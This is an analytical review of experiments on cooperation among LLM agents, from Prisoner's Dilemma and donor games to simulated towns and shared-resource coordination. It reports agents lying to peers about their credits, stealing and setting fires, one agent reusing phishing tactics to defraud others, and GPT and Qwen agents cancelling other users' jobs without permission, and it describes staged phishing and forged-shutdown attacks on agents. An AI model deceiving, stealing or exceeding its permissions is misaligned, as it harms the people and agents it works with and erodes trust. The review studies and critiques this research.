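Much of the effect comes from the line in the prompt that reports the neighbours' last moves. When Qiu removed it, mutual cooperation fell to between 23 and 25% in all four networks, and the differences between the networks disappeared. But removing the record of past moves from the two-player games hardly changed cooperation. These agents seem to have followed their assigned type and the local norm, and shown little of the reciprocity that lets tit-for-tat survive.

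Qiu also changed the personalities of the five best-connected agents (the hubs) in the scale-free network. The rate of mutual cooperation was 43.8% with random types, 67.5% when the hubs had a sociable feeling type, and 28.0% when they had a commanding thinking type. In two other runs, feeling hubs raised the rate by only 14 and 6 percentage points, while thinking hubs lowered it by 20 and 22.

The claim that hubs "strictly dictate" the outcome is too strong. Hubs play in a large share of the games, so some of the change comes from their own moves. Still, a bad hub did damage in every run, while the benefit of a good one was much less predictable.

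### Clusters that form and collapse

Agents in the simulation by Hishiki and colleagues could move away from a bad neighbour, which Qiu's agents couldn't do. Two cooperators each gained 1 point, two defectors each lost 1, and a defector took 2 points from a cooperator. The program divided these payoffs by one plus the distance between the agents, so cooperators benefited from moving closer together and every agent benefited from moving away from defectors.

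Scattered Gemini 2.0 Flash agents with no record of past encounters soon gathered into a large, stable cluster of cooperators. When agents remembered one encounter per neighbour, small clusters repeatedly formed, were invaded by defectors and collapsed. When they remembered three, they ended up scattered and mostly defecting, with an average of 2.5 neighbours instead of 17.6.

The .55 correlation between agreeableness and cooperation comes from the one-encounter condition, so agreeableness predicted which agents cooperated more but did not keep the clusters together.

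Cooperation collapsed as memory grew, which resembles the memory curse, but this may not happen in every model. In Gemma 3 4B, cooperation rose from 28% with no memory to 77% with three remembered encounters, and dense clusters formed. This reversal is provisional because a revised version of the paper leaves out the Gemma results pending further validation.

Hishiki and colleagues attributed the difference to how the two models interpret the past. They used a program to rate the emotional tone of sentences in which agents mentioned earlier events. As memory grew, the tone became more negative for Gemini and less negative for Gemma. The same pattern appeared in the first 30 time steps, before cooperation had settled, which they took as evidence that it comes from the models themselves. But even a short history can contain more defections in one population than in another. Giving both models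 identical records would be a better test.

### Personality descriptions that agents inherit

None of these agents could copy a more successful one. *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior* (Suzuki and Arita, 2024) added inheritance to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of 30 agents had a personality description of about ten words. Llama 2 13B read the description and chose a move for each of the 16 possible records of the last two rounds, and those moves became the agent's fixed strategy.

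Every agent played every other for 20 rounds, with a 5% chance that a move would be reversed. Mutual cooperation earned each agent 4 points instead of the usual 3, so exploiting a cooperator gained only 1 extra point. Agents then reproduced in proportion to their average score. Occasionally, the model reworded an inherited description to make it more cooperative or more selfish, with the direction chosen at random.

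Over 15 runs of 1,000 generations, the average cooperation rate was 31%, and populations spent most of their time below that. In one run, cooperation stayed near 5% for about 300 generations, later climbed to 75% and then dropped to 15% within about 50 generations.

We'd expect such collapses if unconditional cooperators can spread among tit-for-tat players. In that group, an agent that always cooperates earns as much as the others, so selection doesn't remove it. Once there are enough of these agents, a defector can do well by exploiting them. Suzuki and Arita didn't test this explanation, but some of their word statistics fit it. Agents whose descriptions contained "gently" cooperated about 80% of the time, and in 40% of all rounds they cooperated while the other player defected.

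The highest earners had more mixed descriptions, such as "Prioritizes team achievements with personal development in mind, thriving in collaborative environments." These agents succeeded through mutual cooperation. Other high earners claimed to care genuinely about people's feelings while putting their own growth first, and did well partly by defecting against cooperators.

As a control, Suzuki and Arita let the 16 moves evolve directly, without descriptions, and cooperation averaged 50%. They suggest that rewording a description can change a strategy a lot or hardly at all, so populations that evolve through descriptions get stuck in defection for longer. However, flipping moves at random pushes any strategy toward cooperating half the time, so selection may explain little of the control's higher rate.

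### Two stable outcomes

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Personality in LLM Agents*, extended this model with GLM-4-Air and DeepSeek-V3. Agents in the earlier work already reproduced according to their payoffs, so they are wrong to say it lacked natural selection. Their own selection rule was harsher. After 30 agents had played 30 rounds in random pairs, the researchers replaced the descriptions of the lower-earning half with copies of the top half's.

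Zeng and colleagues also stopped telling the model which way to change a personality. After each round, every agent had a 5% chance of restating its own description in at most ten words. Within 50 generations, nearly every population had settled into consistent cooperation or consistent defection.

| | Runs | Ended in cooperation | Ended in defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GLM-4-Air** | 50 | 25 | 22 |
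| **GLM-4-Air, 10% chance of restating** | 16 | 7 | 9 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 16 | 10 | 5 |
| **DeepSeek-V3, 10% chance of restating** | 16 | 15 | 0 |

The paper describes the two outcomes as roughly equally likely, which fits GLM but not DeepSeek. DeepSeek populations started less cooperative than GLM populations (42% compared with 63%) but more often ended up cooperative.

Agreeableness and cooperation rose and fell together. The median correlation within a run was .92 for DeepSeek and .69 for GLM, though in GLM openness correlated slightly more strongly with cooperation, at .82. This doesn't show that agreeable agents spread because they earned more. Each agent had a 5% chance of restating its personality after each of 30 rounds, which averages 1.5 times per generation. If DeepSeek tends to make a description slightly nicer each time, populations would drift toward agreeableness even without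 selection. The streak of 15 cooperative outcomes with more frequent restating is some evidence of this drift. Copying descriptions at random, regardless of points, would show how much selection contributed.

### Generosity over ten generations

An earlier experiment, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, December 2024), raises the same question. Populations of 12 agents played a donor game. In each round, one agent in a pair decided how much of its resources to give up, and the other received double that amount. No two agents met twice, so an agent could gain from generosity only if others learned of it. The donor could see what the recipient had given in its last turn as donor, what that recipient's partner had given before that, and so on, up to three steps back.

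After 12 rounds, the richer half of the agents survived. New agents replaced the rest and read the survivors' strategies as advice before writing their own. Over ten generations, populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous on average, Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little, and GPT-4o became less generous. These models are now old, and each result comes from only five runs.

Two of the five Claude populations failed to build up cooperation. They started with average donations of 44% and 47%, while the other three started at 50% or more. Vallinder and Hughes suspect there is a threshold below which a population can't recover, though five runs are too few to establish one.

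Selection alone probably doesn't explain the rise. In the best Claude run, survivors were more generous than the agents they outlasted in only six of the ten generations. But new Claude agents often gave more than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents often gave less. As with DeepSeek's personality descriptions, how a model rewrites an inherited strategy may matter as much as whose strategy it inherits.

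Vallinder and Hughes also let donors give up some of their own resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer. Claude populations did better with the option available, although they used it in only 0.06% of encounters. The threat of punishment might have helped, but results varied so much between runs that the improvement might also have been luck.

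### Aggressive and cooperative strategies compete

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) removed rewriting from the process, which makes selection easier to see. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote aggressive, cooperative or neutral strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and GPT-4o turned them into code. "Aggressive" again mainly means quick to defect.

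Each population had 12 players, all using strategies from the same model. For every match, each player drew a new strategy of its assigned attitude, and each match lasted 1,000 rounds. After every player had played all the others, the program picked one player to copy, with higher earners more likely to be picked, and the copy replaced a random player. This continued until only one attitude was left.

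The table gives the share of 100 runs in which the aggressive attitude took over. The last row gives the share expected if points made no difference. In the "refined" rows, the model had first criticised and rewritten its strategies. "Errors" means each move had a 10% chance of being reversed.

| | Equal start | Equal start, errors | Two-thirds aggressive | Two-thirds aggressive, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
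| **GPT-4o** | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| **GPT-4o, refined** | 19% | 28% | 49% | 63% |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refined** | 16% | 37% | 50% | 60% |
| **By chance** | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

Selection mostly worked against aggression. When the attitudes started in equal shares and play had no errors, the cooperative attitude took over in about half the runs for both models, and the neutral one in most of the others. The cooperative strategies did well because their cooperation was conditional. GPT-4o's cooperative strategies cooperated with each other in nearly every round, but with aggressive strategies in only 37% of rounds.

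The published payoffs explain why GPT-4o's aggressive strategies did better when they started with a larger share. Adding aggressive players lowers a cooperative player's average score more than an aggressive player's. With four players of each attitude, an aggressive player averages about 2.1 points a round and a cooperative one about 2.5. With eight aggressive players, both average about 1.94, so the outcome is close to chance.

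Errors generally helped aggressive strategies, and Willis and colleagues suggest this is because errors make exploitation harder to recognise. Errors also reduced the points earned through cooperation. Two cooperative Claude strategies earned 2.99 points a round without errors and only 2.07 with them, because accidental defections set off retaliation.

They warn that refinement could make aggression more viable, and in most conditions it did. But when GPT-4o populations started with an aggressive majority and made no errors, refinement lowered the takeover rate from 66% to 49%. The refined aggressive strategies also cooperated more, so their takeover does less damage.

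### Does selection favour agreeable agents?

Retaliation is easy in two-player matches because only one opponent could have defected. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, moved to group games in which a strategy receives only the number of players who cooperated in the previous round. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote strategies with a selfish or a collective attitude. A population of 512 simulated users then copied the model and attitude of peers who earned more.

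In larger groups, selfish strategies came to dominate and everyone's earnings ended up low. Group size matters because, in a public goods game that doubles the pot, a contributor gets back half of each point contributed in a group of 4 but only 0.03 points in a group of 64. A strategy that stops contributing because of one free-rider also hurts everyone else and barely affects the free-rider. The copying rule wasn't especially harsh, since a user copied an equally successful peer half the time and the largest possible gap in earnings raised that to only 73%.

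Selection doesn't reliably favour agreeable agents. It favoured cooperative ones when two players met for many rounds and the cooperative strategies withheld cooperation from aggressors. Where agents inherited personality descriptions, selfish ones prevailed most of the time in Llama 2 populations, while either type could prevail in GLM and DeepSeek populations. None of these experiments had agents that trust everyone compete with equally friendly agents that retaliate. Based on payoffs alone, the two would do equally well until a defector arrived.

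## Mixed populations and the influence of other agents

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos paired their four models with one another to test what happens when a defector arrives. In the named Prisoner's Dilemma with one-word answers, the three larger models cooperated in all 50 rounds when they played each other, as they had with copies of themselves. But every pairing that included Llama-3-8B, which habitually defected, fell into mutual defection. Based on the published averages, the larger partner cooperated in at most about three of the 50 rounds.

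They call this contagion and describe it as one agent ending cooperation in a mixed population, but all the games had two players. A larger model that stops cooperating with a constant defector is protecting itself, and tit-for-tat would do the same after one round. Contagion would mean that the larger model then defected against a third agent that had not defected, and no game tested that.

In the pairings, the larger models stopped cooperating after a few defections, even though their cooperation depended so heavily on the word "Cooperate" that it seemed automatic. Under these labels, they were both cooperative and hard to exploit. When the models reasoned step by step first, both patterns weakened and results varied a lot between runs.

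### Five towns with the same rules

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) gave agents many more ways to treat each other well or badly. They ran five simulated towns for 15 days each, with ten agents per town and the same roles, rules and starting resources. In each of four towns, a single model ran all ten agents. In the fifth, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5-mini ran two agents each, and Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash ran three each.

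The agents had more than 120 tools, including ones for moving, talking, voting and publishing. They lost energy constantly and died if it ran out. Recharging required credits, which agents earned by presenting their achievements to the others, who voted on grants. Three tools let an agent punch someone, steal up to 10 credits or set a building on fire. These tools worked even though their descriptions called the acts illegal or criminal.

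The crime totals below come from the company's web announcement, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, and the other figures mostly from the paper.

| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Verified lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 0 | 10 | 18 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 683 | 10 | 5 |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast** | 183 | 0 (all dead in about four days) | 4 |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 2 | 0 (all dead within seven days) | 0 |
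| **Mixed** | 352 | 3 | 12 |

The Grok and Gemini towns both averaged about 46 crimes a day while they lasted, although the Grok town looks much less violent. Violence alone can't explain why the Grok agents died, since all ten Gemini agents survived. The GPT-5-mini agents died because they didn't take the actions they needed to survive, so we can't infer much from their two crimes about how cooperative they were.

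The most peaceful town had the most verified lies. Typically, an agent told several others that it had no credits and was about to shut down, when the town's ledger showed it had credits to spend. The count exaggerates the problem, because a lie told to five agents counts five times. Still, agents that never attack each other can evidently cheat each other, so a crime count of zero isn't evidence that agents behave well in general.

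### Claude agents among other models

Emergence AI reports that Claude agents adopted intimidation and theft in the mixed town, and suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. What the logs show is narrower. Only one of the two Claude agents, Kade, broke any rules. A Gemini agent called Flora had been setting fire to buildings for days, and by day 10 it had burned Kade's home twice and the library twice. Kade then threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Kade committed no other violations in 4,122 actions. (The threat isn't even one of the three acts that the paper defines as crimes.)

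This looks more like retaliation than a newly learned norm, because an agent that had picked up the town's habits would presumably also have robbed agents that hadn't harmed it.

In the Claude-only town, the agent with Kade's role took 1,826 actions without a violation. At the rate in the mixed town, we'd expect only 1.3 violations in that many actions, so finding none isn't surprising. The other nine Claude agents in the Claude-only town committed no crimes either, which is stronger evidence of a difference between the towns, but the comparison is imperfect because nobody had burned down their homes. Lying showed the opposite pattern, with none of the mixed town's 12 verified lies coming from a Claude agent, although with only two such agents this could be chance.

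The Grok agents changed more, with violations making up 4.6% of their actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues attribute this to a mostly well-behaved population restraining them. That is plausible, but the fights in the Grok town were often chains of retaliation, so Grok agents may simply have had less to retaliate against in the mixed town.

Grok's roles also differed between the two towns. In its own town, Grok played the conflict mediator, which was told to "manufacture productive conflict", partly through physical confrontations. Gemini played that role in the mixed town. Comparing only the three roles that Grok played in both towns would separate the influence of peers from that of the role.

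Agents in the mixed town sometimes behaved very differently despite sharing a model. Two of the three Gemini agents committed 91% of the violations in the paper's breakdown by agent, while the third, the conflict mediator, committed three.

### How far to trust the town results

The violations listed by agent for the mixed town add up to 237, but the announcement gives 352. One passage in the paper attributes 56 arsons to Flora, while the breakdown by agent lists 28. A punch also counts the same as a burned building. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and report that the overall pattern was consistent, but the figures come from one run per town that they chose as representative. They used cheaper models rather than each developer's best.

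The prompts encouraged some of the harm. Agents had to keep up their "influence", and the prompt listed punching and intimidation among the ways to do it, though it also said that physical violence was criminal. Flora's role included using resources to "destabilize rivals". The description of the arson tool reserved it for characters "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". Agents in every town received the same text, so the text alone can't explain the differences between towns. But because of these prompts, the crime rates are weak evidence of how often the models would do harm in ordinary work.

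Akkil and colleagues also write that the rules prohibited deception, but neither the constitution they publish nor the warnings they quote from the prompt mention deception. The agents that lied may therefore not have known of any such rule.

Emergence also has a commercial interest, since according to Verdict it builds AI agents and the systems that coordinate them for businesses. In its announcement, Emergence argues that training alone can't keep such agents within bounds and that they need formally verified safety systems around them. The differences between the towns are large enough to take seriously, but one staged world can't establish that conclusion.

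### False messages and a second set of towns

Emergence started a second experiment in June 2026 with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026) describes seven single-model towns and a mixed one, while Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, mentions only seven in all. This time the researchers staged three attacks: phishing messages on day 4, a forged letter about a planned shutdown on day 10, and the release of a tool for searching other agents' private diaries on day 13.

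In the Gemini town, one agent identified the phishing within minutes but later copied the attackers' style to trick other agents out of credits. This is a better example of harmful behaviour spreading than Kade's thefts, because the targets hadn't provoked it.

Correcting a false belief was harder than spreading one. An agent in the DeepSeek town found out in under three hours that no law required a shutdown, and published a correction. Over the next five days, agents in that town still referred to the shutdown as a real threat in more than 500 queries, including 56 from the agent that had published the correction.

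The towns differed most in how they used the diary tool. Nine Gemini agents ran 185 searches, 140 of them by one agent. The GPT agents ran 11 and didn't read anyone else's notes. These accounts are second-hand and mostly describe single incidents, so they deserve less weight than the logs from the first experiment. Qubit also notes that the company sells services based on the kind of protection it recommends.

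### Steering a group away from sycophancy

Steering all agents away from sycophancy might keep them from accepting each other's claims too readily. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* as one of 13 ways to stop conversations between agents from narrowing.

In their basic setup, three copies of a model chatted for up to 1,000 rounds without a set topic. The researchers converted the text from every ten rounds into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They measured how far the conversation had moved by comparing each embedding *e* with the first one:

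distance = 1 − cos(*e*, *e*₁)

The distance is 0 for identical directions and 1 for perpendicular ones. Over the last 500 rounds, it averaged 0.19. The agents kept using new words but stayed close to where they had started. In a separate comparison with matched topics and lengths, people's discussions on Reddit ranged more widely than the agents' did.

Steering against sycophancy didn't reliably increase the range of the conversations. Neither did combining models from different families or using versions with weaker safety training. Reinforcement learning for diversity made separate conversations less alike, but only because the agents ended up producing different nonsense in each one.

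Kong and colleagues found a similar slowdown when a single model kept responding to its own output. So agreement between agents may not be the main cause, which would explain why reducing sycophancy didn't help. But most interventions had only three 200-round runs per model, so the test could have missed a moderate effect.

The measure also doesn't capture conformity in the usual sense, because two agents can disagree while staying on one topic, or agree while changing the subject. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether steering would help a group reject a false rumour or a bad majority decision. To find out, researchers would have to steer every agent in a group and record its choices.

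### Separate agents for separate users

Groups can also do badly when no agent is hostile and nobody spreads a rumour. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied users who had to share something scarce. Either a single coordinator acted for all of them or each user had a separate agent. The researchers used newer models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.8-max. (The work was part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which develops Claude.)

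In the first of four settings, researchers shared an overnight computing budget. In the second, programmers needed their fixes included before a release deadline. In the third, urgent patients called a fully booked clinic, and in the fourth, a group shared a food order or a booking. Scores are percentages of the best possible result, except in the clinic, where they are the percentage of patients treated successfully.

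| | Coordinator | Separate agents that can exchange messages |
|---|---|---|
| **Computing budget, Opus 5** | 64% | 30% |
| **Computing budget, Sonnet 5** | 32% | 12% |
| **Software release, Opus 5** | 92% | 81% |
| **Software release, Sonnet 5** | 93% | 78% |
| **Clinic, Opus 5** | 84% | 71% |
| **Clinic, Sonnet 5** | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, the coordinator met a particular user's request about twice as often as the separate agents did. With the computing budget, one Sonnet 5 agent acting for everyone did about as well as a team of Opus 5 agents, so the arrangement mattered as much as the choice between those two models.

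Selfishness doesn't seem to be the main problem. When teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. The software teams had no way to decide whose request should take priority, and the order in which fixes went in had little to do with their value. Once the agents knew the release manager's priorities and a team lead had dropped the least important fix, the teams reached 97%, slightly above the coordinator.

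The coordinator has an advantage because it sees every request. But in the clinic, Opus 5 teams usually had the information they needed. When they failed an urgent patient whose details had arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the relevant facts in 80% of cases. In matched runs, Opus 5 teams did better without messages (81%) than with them (70%), though agents without messages could still read shared patient notes.

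Some failures occurred because agents were too considerate. Opus 5 agents often gave an urgent patient a later date rather than move someone's routine appointment. Three instructions, including one against offering alternatives to a same-day visit, raised the team's success rate from 71% to 95%. The coordinator's rate was 84%, but that figure appears to come from the original instructions.

In the computing budget runs, by contrast, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with these takeovers usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, though the users whose jobs were cancelled or shrunk would presumably not consider that a success. Restraint toward other agents can lower the group's total, as with the cooperative apple pickers that wouldn't attack.

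### Rules compared with models

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of changing the rules and changing the model. It tested GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Every model played with every other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a trust game, a public goods game and the traveler's dilemma. The prompt told each model to maximise its own points.

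Without extra rules, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Tewolde and colleagues then tried several changes:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** partners change every round, but each player sees its partner's recent record. A fuller version adds the records of the partner's earlier partners.
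- **Mediation:** players can let a mediator choose for them, and they know its plan in advance.
- **Contracts:** players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

The last two can make cooperation the best choice for a selfish agent. In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner 0. The mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating then gives a player at least as much as any other choice, whatever the partner does. For example, if the partner delegates, delegating gives 2 and defecting gives only 1.

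A contract could make a lone defector give its partner 2 points. The defector then ends with 1 point and the cooperator with 2, so an agent gets 2 points for cooperating and 1 for defecting, whatever its partner does. The agents had to propose such mediators and contracts themselves and vote on them.

In the table, 0% is what players earn if everyone defects and 100% is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average after a simulated selection process in which better-scoring models became more common.

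| Rule | Average | Lowest-scoring model | Highest-scoring model | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 7% | −13% | 14% | 2% |
| **Reputation, fuller record** | 23% | 9% | 32% | not tested |
| **Reputation** | 32% | 20% | 40% | not tested |
| **Repetition** | 59% | 50% | 65% | 99% |
| **Mediation** | 70% | 24% | 87% | 100% |
| **Contracts** | 80% | 45% | 114% | 100% |

The rules affected scores more than the choice of model did. Changing the rule moved the average score from 7% to 80%. Averaged over all six conditions, GPT-4o scored 28% and the other five models scored between 45% and 51%, as calculated from the published scores.

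That comparison slightly favours the rules, because a new rule affects every player, whereas a model's score measures only how well it does among the same six models. A low score can also mean that other models exploited it, as they did GPT-4o without extra rules. The mix of models matters too. Under repetition, selection raised the average from 59% to 99% as weaker models disappeared. With no extra rules, selection removed the little cooperation there was. A better mix of models therefore helped only where the rules already made cooperation worthwhile.

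Reputation worked surprisingly badly. Tewolde and colleagues prove that the fuller record can sustain complete cooperation between self-interested players, yet the agents cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record yet. The fuller record seemed to work even worse, although the difference between the two versions is well within the uncertainty. Both findings resemble the memory curse, in which agents cooperated less as they saw more of the past.

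The town results suggest the opposite, since the number of crimes ranged from 0 to 683 under the same rules. The instructions probably explain much of the difference between the game and the towns. Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its points in a small game, which left little room for a model's own tendencies. The town agents had open-ended goals and could choose from more than 120 tools.

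The rules also differed in whether the software enforced them. In the towns, the prompt prohibited theft, but the theft tool still worked. In CoopEval, the program automatically carried out the mediator's plan and the contract's payments. That is easy to arrange in a game played for points, but agents from different companies would first need a mediator they all trust or a way to enforce the payments.
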